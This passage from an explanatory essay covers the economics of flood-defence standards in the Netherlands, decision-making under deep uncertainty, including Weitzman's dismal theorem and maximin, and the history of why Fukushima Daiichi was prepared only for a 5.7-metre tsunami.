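Zutphen has less than a tenth as much to lose as the Betuwe, but its optimum is stricter because its dykes are so much cheaper to improve. On the island of Terschelling, the legal standard was already higher than the economic calculation could justify. (The comparison is not exact, because the old standards gave the probability of a water level and the optima give the probability of a flood. Kind estimated that real floods were two to five times more likely than the legal figures suggested.)

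Across all the areas, the best return period in years was about 38 times the ratio of damage to the cost of a tenfold improvement. Van Dantzig's simple formula gives 42 at the same discount rate, so the refinements changed the overall relationship little. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* also reports that, for 73 stretches of dyke, an adapted version of his method agrees well with the economic optima behind the current standards.

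The optima are uncertain. Kind varied the inputs at random 10,000 times and found that the upper end of an optimum's 80% range was typically five times the lower end. A calculated optimum of 1 in 2,000 might therefore be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The ranking of the areas was much more robust than the individual numbers.

New legal standards took effect in 2017. They cover more than 200 stretches of dyke and range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000,000 per year, according to Dutch Water Sector, a trade publication. They are no longer purely economic. By 2050 at the latest, nobody behind the dykes should face a yearly chance of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000, according to the Delta Programme, the government's flood protection programme. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* explains that planners calculated the protection needed to meet this limit, to reach the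 economic optimum and to limit the risk of many deaths at once, and that the strictest of the three determined the standard.

The individual limit matters most where a flood would be deadly but few people live. Kind's figures for the eastern part of Zuid-Beveland, in Zeeland, put the economically optimal chance of flooding at 1 in 1,100 per year and imply that a flood would kill about 2.4% of the people affected. Each of them would then face a yearly chance of death of roughly 1 in 46,000, more than twice the limit. On this rough calculation, meeting the limit would require a flood chance below about 1 in 2,400 per year, even though the extra protection costs more than the damage it prevents.

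A limit on individual risk is not enough by itself, because small risks add up across many people, just as they do across many reactor sites. In an example from TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a technical fault in a car causes 0.01 deaths per year if 1,000 cars have it, but 100 deaths per year if ten million do.

### Putting a value on lives

Van Dantzig was reluctant to put a price on human lives, but leaving them out of the calculation would have valued them at nothing. He considered using what the state already spent on preventing deaths, for example at railway crossings and in factories. The state paid very large sums in a few cases that drew public attention and refused small sums that could have saved many lives.

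He then tried doubling the material losses to account for the dead. He estimated that this valued each life lost in the 1953 flood at about 100,000 guilders, more than he thought anyone would accept as a general norm. (Dividing the material losses by the 1,800 deaths gives about a million.) Any figure that did seem acceptable would have barely raised the dykes. He finally recommended multiplying *V* by a factor chosen by the responsible authorities, since science could not determine it.

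Economists now usually start from what people would pay to reduce their own risk. Suppose a million people would each pay €9 a year to cut their yearly chance of dying in a flood from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. Together they would pay €9 million a year, and on average nine fewer would die each year. The value of a statistical life is then €1 million. It is a price for many small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

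Dutch researchers surveyed households in this way and arrived at about €7 million per life. Kind used that figure, along with €100,000 for a serious injury and €2,500 for the distress and inconvenience of each evacuated person. Together these made up about 30% of the total damage on average.

In the invented example, a flood that also killed 1,000 people would add €7 billion to the €10 billion of other losses. The best flood probability would fall from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 26,000, and the dyke would need to be only 23 centimetres higher. Someone who thinks the 1-in-100,000-year dyke is right would have to value each of those lives at about €55 million, or justify the dyke on other grounds.

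### Discounting the future

The interest rate in van Dantzig's formula is also a discount rate, which determines how much future losses count today. At 3%, €1 million of damage a century from now counts as about €52,000. At 5.5%, the rate the Dutch government prescribed for most projects when Kind did his analysis, the same damage counts as less than €5,000.

The usual argument for discounting is that money not spent on a dyke can earn a return elsewhere, and that later generations will probably be richer. But the result depends heavily on the discount rate. In the invented example, the best flood probability is 1 in 8,400 at 5.5% and 1 in 46,000 at 1%. The 1-in-100,000-year dyke would be best only at a rate below about 0.5%.

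Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on an interest rate at a "rather haphazardly chosen moment". Part of the answer is to account for the rising value of the property behind the dyke. In his simplest treatment of this growth, only the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate matters. He put interest at 3.5 to 4.5% and growth at 1.5 to 2.5%, a difference of about 2%.

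Policymakers still face an ethical choice about whether to give future people's welfare less weight simply because they live later. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) note that some economists think the rate at which this weight declines should be zero. They themselves leave the rate to policymakers and say no single value is correct. An engineer who uses the official rate therefore adopts a view about future generations, perhaps without noticing.

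### Who bears the loss

Minimising the expected total makes sense for someone who can absorb the losses. A government can spread the cost of a flood over all its taxpayers, but a household that loses everything can't rely on its losses averaging out over time. Most people would pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin, and economists call the difference a risk premium.

Kind added a premium of 8% to the material damage. He assumed that a flood would cost a household half its consumption and that the government would cover 75% of the loss, leaving the household one-eighth poorer. If the government covered only half the loss, the premium would be 41%. The same formula gives about 370% if the government pays nothing. If all the losses in the invented example fell on uncompensated households, the best flood probability would be about 1 in 72,000 instead of 1 in 15,000.

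So how much protection is worth buying depends on how much compensation people receive after a flood. The Dutch government has no legal duty to pay a fixed share of flood losses, and Kind based the 75% figure on smaller disasters. He and his colleagues therefore called on the government to accept responsibility for compensation if it used their results to set policy.

### Losses that nobody can repair

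Van Dantzig's basic model assumes that people rebuild after every flood, so that the area can flourish and flood again. But he knew that if enough land flooded, the country might no longer have the resources to drain it, resettle the population and rebuild industry. He sketched a curve of losses that rises with the flooded area, jumps where recovery becomes impossible, and levels off where the country can no longer exist. He saw no way to estimate how likely such a flood was or what it would cost.

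A permanent loss is larger than the value of the buildings, because it includes everything that people would have done there afterwards. That justifies more protection, but only a limited amount. If the loss in the invented example were 100 times as large, the best dyke would be two metres higher. Only an infinite loss would justify raising the dyke without limit, and it would also justify unlimited spending on every other precaution against such a loss, however unlikely the precaution was to help. The formula would then be no use for deciding how to divide the money between them.

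A euro matters more to a country that has just lost half its income, so counting every euro equally is misleading when losses are national in scale. A euro also matters more to a country that has already spent much of its income on protection, so large catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time.

### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck show this with two catastrophes that will both happen at a known future date unless society acts. Each would halve consumption, and society can avert each one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and later. Welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer.

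| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up to 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe if the other remained. Averting each one costs 35%, so both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the best choice is to avert only one. After paying for the first, society is poorer and would give up at most 33% of what is left to avert the second, which is less than it costs.

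Their general rule is that "benefits add but costs multiply". Let *B* be the benefit of averting a catastrophe and *K* the cost, both measured as proportional changes in utility. If society is going to avert catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 as well only if

*B*₂ / *K*₂ > 1 + *B*₁

In the example, *B* is 0.67 and *K* is 0.54 for each catastrophe, so the ratio of *B* to *K* is 1.24, well short of the 1.67 required. With more than two catastrophes, starting with the worst and working down the list can go wrong, because the best combination may leave out the worst one.

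The interaction can also make protection more valuable. If only one of these catastrophes threatened, society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert it. The second threat raises this to 40%, because losing consumption does more harm to people whom the other catastrophe may have made poorer.

A single dyke is too small for any of this to matter, since its cost hardly changes national income. But many small projects together can have the same effect as a large one. Martin and Pindyck consider many identical catastrophes. Averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. With the same measure of welfare as before, society should avert only 17 of them. If people are more averse to risk, the number falls to nine or six.

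Martin and Pindyck also tried the method on seven real threats, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, floods and a climate catastrophe. The benefit of averting each one exceeded its cost, but averting all seven was never the best policy. With moderate aversion to risk, the best policy left out earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With strong aversion, it included the climate catastrophe and left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They call their inputs speculative and largely illustrative, so these results are not recommendations.

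The result also depends on Martin and Pindyck's assumption that protection permanently takes a fixed share of consumption. If the costs and benefits changed the growth rate of consumption instead, the ordinary cost-benefit test would work for each project separately. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge this but consider a fixed share more reasonable. A favourable cost-benefit ratio is therefore not enough to justify a very large programme, which might one day include spending on risks from advanced AI, unless we also know what else society is paying to prevent.

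## What if the probabilities are wrong?

Van Dantzig's formula converts a flood probability into a dyke height, so any error in the probability ends up in the dyke. In the invented example, the builders added 2.19 metres because they believed that each metre made floods ten times rarer, and they expected a flood about once in 15,000 years. If each metre in fact makes floods only three times rarer, the yearly probability is

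0.01 / 3^2.19 ≈ 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,100. The chance that the sea tops the dyke within a century rises from 0.65% to 8.6%. People are unlikely to discover the mistake by watching the sea, because even the weaker dyke has a better than 90% chance of getting through the century dry.

### Why rare events are hard to estimate

A century of records has a 99% chance of containing no flood of the 1-in-10,000-year size. If the real chance of that flood is 1 in 1,000 per year, the records still have a 90% chance of containing none. A century without such a flood is therefore weak evidence about which figure is right. Engineers have to work from smaller, more common events and assume that the pattern continues. Van Dantzig and Hemelrijk drew two lines through data from a single gauge, and the lines gave chances of the water reaching 5 metres that differed by a factor of 21.

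The way probability falls as events get larger also matters. On the invented coast, floods that exceed a given height do so by 43 centimetres on average, whether the height is two metres or six. Losses often follow a fat-tailed distribution instead, in which the probability of exceeding a size *x* falls only in proportion to *x*^−*k*. If *k* is 3, an event twice as large is eight times rarer, however large the events become.

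As Conte and Kelly (2021) point out in *Understanding the Improbable*, the largest event on record is then a poor guide to the next record. With *k* = 3, an event that breaks the record will be on average 50% larger than the old record. Hurricane Patricia broke the record for intensity in 2015 by only about 1%, but hurricane damage has a much fatter tail than hurricane intensity. A normal distribution fitted to the damage from American hurricanes implies that 1 storm in 100 costs more than $31.1 billion, but 3 of the 71 storms up to 2017 did.

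After a tsunami in 1983, the Japanese island of Okushiri got a sea wall 4.5 metres high. According to *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015), a tsunami flood of 11 metres came over it in places ten years later. The island then got a wall 11 metres high.

Even a long and accurate record covers only the past. If the sea off the invented coast rises by 30 centimetres, floods will top the dyke twice as often, even though the engineers made no mistake with the data they had.

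Analysts can also underestimate risk when they multiply the failure rates of separate safety systems. Suppose a plant has two backup generators and each fails to start in 1 power cut in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 power cut in 10,000. But if 1 power cut in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both generators, the plant loses both in about 1 in 900. A third generator in the same basement would improve that only to about 1 in 1,000. In March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami about twice as high as the estimate for the site damaged all six outside power lines and 12 of the 13 emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

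### When the analysis itself is flawed

A careful analyst can allow for short records and shared causes and still make a mistake without knowing it. For very small risks, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the risk that the analysis reports, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The probability that a reader needs is

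P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

where the bar means "given that the analysis is". Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The first term is then about 1 in a billion and the second is 1 in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

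A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite one estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

A probability can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the theory but left lithium-7's contribution out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced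 figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

Before the RHIC collider in New York State started up, physicists calculated that the risk of it creating a form of matter able to consume the Earth was less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. The argument did have a gap, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety when nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a larger danger.

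The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of the risk if the analysis is flawed. If that risk is set at 1 in 10, the total in the earlier example becomes 1 in 10,000. If it is set at 1 in a billion, the flaw makes no difference. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what number to use. The revised figure of 1 in a million is therefore a guess, but it is still a good reason to distrust the original. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at its Large Hadron Collider at less than 1 in 10^40. No human reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small.

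When a reported risk is almost zero, the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. For moderate risks, a mistake could just as well mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues also explain why their argument doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that an act like dropping a pencil is safe. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause disaster as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper, concluding that a reader who gives it a 90% chance of being wrong should still raise a risk estimate of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

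The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each of two independent arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million. That chance is much higher if both use the same theory or data. Physicists used this approach in the later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars still ruled out a black hole that could quickly swallow the Earth.

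A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw hardly matters for most dykes and dams. With the same numbers as before, it raises a reported risk of 1 in 10,000 by only 1%, though it would double the 1 in 1,000,000 risk set by the strictest Dutch standard. But the chance of a mistake in extrapolating flood frequencies is far higher than 1 in 1,000. If there is a 10% chance that each metre of the invented dyke makes floods only three times rarer, the overall flood probability is 1 in 6,700 per year, more than twice the calculated value.

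### Losses without a ceiling

A flood can destroy no more than what lies behind the dyke, which limits the cost of getting its probability wrong. Some catastrophes may have no such limit. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis in that case and called the result the "dismal theorem". It concerns how much consumption people would give up today to secure one extra unit in the future. They should give up more if the future might be poor, because the extra unit would then be worth more. He makes four assumptions:

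- People are averse to risk, and remain so however poor they become.
- The growth of consumption equals an average plus a random shock, multiplied by a scale factor that determines how large the shocks are.
- Nobody knows the scale factor. Before seeing any data, people give large values a probability that falls only as a power of their size.
- People have a finite number of observations from which to estimate it.

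The amount they would give up is

*β* ∫ exp(−*ηy*) *f*(*y*) d*y*

where *y* is the natural logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, *f*(*y*) its probability density, *η* the aversion to risk and *β* the discount for time. If people knew the scale factor and the shocks were normally distributed, extreme poverty would be so improbable that the total stayed finite. But they have to average over every value that the scale factor might have, including very large ones, and this gives *f*(*y*) a fat tail.

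Suppose that *η* is 2, so that each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and that the probability density falls with the tenth power of the number of halvings. Two halvings are then 1,024 times less likely than one, so they add much less to the expected value of an extra unit. But eleven halvings are only 2.6 times less likely than ten, while the value still quadruples. From about the seventh halving on, each further halving adds more than the last, so the expected value is infinite. With more data, this growth starts at a later halving, but the expected value is still infinite.

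Seven halvings leave people with less than 1% of today's consumption, so the infinite total comes from conditions that nobody would survive. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. This minimum depends on how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction, a kind of statistical value for civilization. The total is then finite, but it grows without limit as that value rises.

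How much society would give up to avoid a catastrophe depends heavily on the value placed on survival, and nobody knows what that value should be. Weitzman considers a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is valued at 1,000 times consumption per head, his formula implies that society would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe. At 100 times, which is roughly the usual estimate for an individual life, it would give up 33%.

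The theorem has little force where people know the damage has a limit, as they do behind a dyke. Weitzman also worried less about asteroids, because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and past collisions. His main concern was climate change. He guessed that gradual policies would leave a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers extremely crude, but thought their crudeness was a reason to worry more.

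William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to nearly every step of Weitzman's argument. Without the floor in Weitzman's model, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that valued consumption this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, and no real society does.

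He also showed that a fat tail is not enough to produce an infinite result. In his simplified version of the theorem, the tail has to be very fat or people very averse to risk, with *η* greater than *k* + 1. Nordhaus examined falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated *k* at about 4.2. Among falls of more than 70% it was about 2.4, which would still require *η* above 3.4, while Weitzman considered 2 plausible. This evidence is only partly reassuring, because the tail looks fatter for the larger falls, and because a ruined country can trade with others or receive their aid, which would be impossible if the whole world were ruined.

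Nordhaus thought the climate figures were too high as well. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of 22 studies, but combining independent studies should narrow the uncertainty. If one study has 10 measurements and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits gives a margin of error more than 15 times too wide. Nordhaus also used Antarctic ice cores to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage such a temperature would do, and the result still depends on where the economist decides to cut off the losses.

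Nordhaus's most practical objection is that the theorem contains no policies. The expected loss from asteroids might be infinite, but if nothing can stop the worst ones, they should not affect what anyone does. He suggests checking whether including rarer events changes the decision. Engineers deciding how far to build from a fault could first consider earthquakes with a yearly chance of at least 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01%. If the best distance stops changing, they can stop adding rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, the decision depends on the most extreme events, and the usual methods may not work. The invented dyke passes this test, because leaving out all floods rarer than 1 in 100,000 does not change its best height.

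The argument over climate change remains unsettled. Conte and Kelly (2021) wrote that researchers had not established whether the losses have a fat or a thin tail, partly because there is little or no evidence of how economies perform after 7°C of warming. Nordhaus concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular mathematics. The infinite result is probably best treated as a warning that the calculation depends on a number nobody can supply, and it does not justify unlimited spending.

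### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Engineers most often respond to uncertainty with a larger safety margin. Suppose they cannot tell whether each extra metre of height on the hypothetical dyke makes floods ten times or three times rarer. The table gives the combined cost of construction and future floods, in millions of euros.

| Metres added | Total cost if floods become ten times rarer per metre | Total cost if floods become three times rarer per metre |
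|---|---|---|
| 2.19 | 131 | 410 |
| 3 | 153 | 274 |
| 3.91 | 196 | 241 |

Building 2.19 metres when 3.91 was right wastes €169 million, while building 3.91 when 2.19 was right wastes only €65 million, so building too high is the less expensive mistake. If the engineers think the two possibilities are equally likely, the best height is 3.31 metres. Even if they think there is only a 10% chance that 3.91 is right, the best height is about 25 centimetres above 2.19.

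A safety margin makes sense when the loss has a limit, extra strength is fairly cheap and the main doubt is how large the event will be. It helps much less against a kind of failure the designers have not thought of. For example, if the generators are in the basement, storing extra fuel for them will not help when the basement floods.

Some regulators might prefer to avoid probabilities by using the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls this "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. The rule ignores how improbable the worst outcome is and how much it costs to avoid. If engineers apply it to the two possibilities in the table, they will build 3.91 metres. If someone then suggests that each metre might only halve the frequency of floods, the engineers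 will have to build about 5.5 metres, however weak the evidence.

The rule gives an even stranger answer when applied to the flood itself, which is to build no dyke at all. The sea could overtop a dyke of any height, so the worst outcome of building one is always a flood plus the money spent on the dyke. That is worse than a flood alone. A strict duty of precaution has a similar problem. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues that such a duty forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

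Sunstein nevertheless finds maximin attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then also recommend eliminating them. The rule matters more when an outcome would be catastrophic and scientists cannot say how likely it is. His earlier book *Laws of Fear* gives this as one reason aggressive measures against global warming might be justified. He has not settled the matter to his satisfaction. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he describes the essay's closing paragraphs as perhaps a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

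Planning for the worst outcome is most reasonable when a measure would remove that outcome, the harm would be irreversible and the cost is bearable. The measure must also not create a comparable danger. Cancelling a single dangerous experiment might meet these conditions, but raising a dyke does not.

Regulators should also be slow to conclude that they have no probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials to cite. People who assess the risks of advanced AI don't have them either. Regulators often have only rough, contested estimates from experts, and they are still making a choice if they do nothing.

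Robust decision making uses several models instead of one. Analysts calculate how each plan would perform under every model and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then revise the plans and repeat this until they find one that does acceptably well across the models. In the table, adding three metres is such a plan. It is not the best choice under either model, but it costs at most €33 million more than the best. Analysts can see this without agreeing on how likely each model is to be right.

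They do have to agree on which models to include. If each metre only halves the frequency of floods, the three-metre plan costs about €218 million more than the best one and no longer looks robust. Analysts need some idea of how plausible that model is to decide whether to include it, so the method reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it. Legal Planet's *cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022) lists robust decision making among several techniques for regulators and asks them to explain how they chose their scenarios.

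Robust decision making is most useful when experts disagree about a few credible models and the builders can change their plans later. In the invented area, they could raise the dyke by three metres now, on foundations wide enough for a taller one, and raise it again if new measurements show that floods are more frequent than they hoped.

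## Why was Fukushima Daiichi built for a smaller tsunami?

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami 3.1 metres high. Later calculations gave higher figures, in one case more than 15 metres. But when a tsunami about 13 metres high arrived in March 2011, the company had prepared the plant for only 5.7 metres.

### From 3.1 to 5.7 metres

The site was originally a coastal bluff about 30 metres high. TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres for the first four reactors and 13 metres for the other two. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the company wanted to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater for cooling. The lower ground was also closer to bedrock, which reduces shaking in an earthquake. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres.

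The design height came from a tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960 and reached 3.1 metres on the Fukushima coast. TEPCO had used the largest tsunami in the local record, but that record was very short. Farther north, a tsunami in 1896 had reached 38 metres in places and killed 22,000 people. The reactors stood nearly seven metres above the design height, but the pumps were less than one metre above it.

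Another company on the same coast started with a similar estimate but built much higher. In 1968, engineers planning the Onagawa plant interviewed local people and concluded that the largest tsunami there would probably be about three metres high. They also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, although they did not know how high these had reached at the site. They put the plant at 14.8 metres. In 2011 the ground sank by a metre and the sea rose to about 13 metres, so the main wave stayed just below the plant. Onagawa is closer to where the great tsunamis of the past began, which partly explains its builders' caution.

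In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. It divides the sea off eastern Japan into zones and assigns each a maximum earthquake from the historical record. TEPCO ran a computer model of earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5, varying their details, and calculated a tsunami height of 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. It voluntarily adopted this height as the plant's new design basis.

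The new level was higher than the ground the seawater pumps stood on. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, neither reviewed the calculation nor updated the plant's licensing documents. Japan's official safety guidelines did not mention tsunamis explicitly until 2006, when they began requiring plants to withstand any tsunami that "could be appropriately postulated to occur even if rarely", but did not specify a height or a probability.

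### What people knew before 2011

Japanese researchers had found layers of tsunami sediment around Sendai, north of the plant. They concluded that massive tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. An event that frequent has about a 4% chance of occurring during the 40 years a Japanese reactor could initially operate. International guidance called for nuclear operators to consider events ten times rarer.

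However, the deposits did not show how high the water had risen at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO looked for more of them near the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu found one account saying that the company found nothing, and another saying that it found traces north of the plant at heights of up to four metres and dismissed them. A lack of deposits at the plant itself would have proved little, because a high cliff had stood there until TEPCO removed most of it.

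The second warning came in July 2002 from the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body. In a long-term assessment, the Headquarters estimated a chance of about 20% that another "tsunami earthquake" would occur within 30 years, and expected its magnitude to be about 8.2. Such an earthquake raises a larger tsunami than its magnitude would suggest. The Headquarters concluded that it could occur anywhere along the offshore trench from northern Sanriku to the Boso peninsula near Tokyo, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. American meteorologists reason similarly when they assume that a storm recorded elsewhere could strike a valley that may have escaped so far by luck.

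According to a 2025 Tokyo High Court judgment, the Cabinet Office's disaster-prevention staff doubted the assessment. Before the assessment was published, they complained that no geological survey supported the claim about areas without recorded tsunami earthquakes. They thought the government should be cautious about large investments on that basis, and they had a warning about the limits of the data added to the preface.

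In 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its estimates from A (high) to D (low). The expected size of the earthquake got an A, but its location and probability each got a C. The Headquarters explained that the probability grade described how reliable the estimate was, not how imminent the earthquake was. A C therefore did not mean that the danger was small, because the true probability could be higher or lower than the estimate. Seismologists who answered a questionnaire in 2004 gave an average weight of 0.6 to the Headquarters' view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that it would not happen off Fukushima.

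TEPCO also had an estimate that, if correct, meant the reactors stood high enough by most standards. In 2004 its consultants gave the two views equal weight and estimated that a tsunami would reach 10 metres at Unit 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years. Giving the government's assessment full weight could at most have doubled that frequency. But the High Court noted that the method was still unfinished before the accident. A few centuries of records were also too short to check such a low frequency.

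None of these warnings predicted what happened in 2011. The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and released about 16 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.2. People could, however, foresee a smaller earthquake whose tsunami might still flood the reactors.

### The estimate of over 15 metres

Published accounts disagree about where the highest estimate came from. The Carnegie Endowment links it to a simulated repeat of the 869 earthquake, while JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* attributes it to the government's 2002 assessment. The High Court's judgment is more reliable on this point because it describes the documents that TEPCO's engineers used. The government supplied the assumption that a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima, and TEPCO calculated the height in 2008 by placing a model of the 1896 earthquake there. A separate calculation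 for the 869 earthquake gave lower figures.

The heights below are in metres above the plant's reference level, which is about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.

| Year | Earthquake assumed | Estimated height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Magnitude of about 7.5 | 5.7 |
| 2008 | The 1896 earthquake, moved to the sea off Fukushima | 9.3 in front of Units 1–4; 10.2 in front of Units 5–6; 13.7 at the north end; 15.7 at the south end |
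| 2008 | A repeat of the 869 earthquake | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| 2009 | As in 2002, with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 |

Both 2008 calculations gave heights of around nine metres for parts of the site, which may be why people confused them. The 15.7-metre figure applies only to the south end. Directly in front of Units 1 to 4, the calculated water level was slightly below the ground the reactors stood on, but the sea would still have flowed in from the side, up to 5.7 metres deep, and flooded the reactor buildings.

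TEPCO's senior executives first saw a higher tsunami estimate on 16 February 2008. In slides handed out at a meeting that included the president, staff estimated the tsunami height at 7.7 metres or more and proposed protecting the seawater pumps. The record shows no questions about the tsunami. The High Court later concluded that the executives had heard a preliminary outline and not approved any policy.

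On 10 June, the engineers presented the 15.7-metre result to the deputy head of the nuclear division. The height astonished him and the others in the room. To keep the water out, a wall alone would have to stand about 10 metres above ground that was already 10 metres above sea level, although an offshore breakwater could reduce the wall's height to about 3 metres. The engineers admitted that the government's assessment gave no clear grounds for its claim, but said the claim could not be ruled out scientifically. They also expected it to come up in the regulator's review of the plant, because some of the experts who had worked on the assessment would take part.

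In their slides, the engineers mentioned a "risk" in showing the results to outside experts, and said that TEPCO could not finish construction before its safety report was due in June 2009. They may have feared committing the company to an unchecked result, or feared what outsiders would demand. The deputy head asked for further studies of the hazard, the permits for a breakwater and ways to protect equipment, but did not decide whether to build anything.

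By early August, TEPCO planned to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to examine the government's assessment, and to build whatever defenses the society's answer required. That was a defensible way to settle a scientific dispute, and other companies were also divided over the assessment. The owner of the Tokai-2 plant, farther south, was already planning as if the assessment was right, while Onagawa's owner intended to ask experts to confirm that it did not need to do the same. But TEPCO kept its reactors running while it waited, with no interim protection against the larger tsunami.

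In November 2010, TEPCO told an international symposium that the highest water level expected at the plant was 5.7 metres. The following February, the regulator allowed Unit 1 to run for another ten years without a new assessment of the tsunami hazard. TEPCO reported the 2008 results to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

### Protection other than a higher wall

The earthquake on 11 March cut all the external power lines, and the three running reactors shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the plant still needed electricity for cooling. Diesel generators supplied it until the tsunami arrived about 45 minutes after the earthquake. Ten kilometres out, the largest wave was about six metres high, but waves reflected from the land reinforced it near the plant. It reached about 13 metres at the shore and ran up to a height of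 14 or 15 metres across much of the site.

The water destroyed the seawater pumps, which removed heat from the reactors and cooled most of the generators. It flooded the batteries of Units 1 and 2 and the switchgear through which workers could have connected an outside power source. The fuel in all three reactors then melted.

TEPCO could have prevented this without keeping the sea off the site. The Carnegie Endowment lists several measures that experts considered well understood:

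- putting generators and batteries on higher ground or in watertight bunkers
- making the connections between the emergency power supply and the safety systems watertight
- protecting the seawater pumps, or providing another way to get rid of the heat

The plant needed these measures in combination. Units 2 and 4 each had one generator above the basement, but both units still lost power. TEPCO had placed emergency equipment low in the buildings to protect it from earthquakes, but experts told the Carnegie Endowment that the equipment would have been just as safe on higher ground with a suitable platform.

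These measures depend less than a sea wall does on estimating the wave's height correctly. If a wall is a metre too low, the sea can pour over it and flood every basement behind it (a cliff-edge effect). A watertight room protects its generator against both an 11-metre and a 15-metre wave if the doors and seals withstand the pressure. Several European countries had strengthened their plants after a flood at Blayais in France in 1999, and Japanese operators knew about it. Within weeks of the Fukushima disaster, Japanese companies announced similar work at Hamaoka and other plants.

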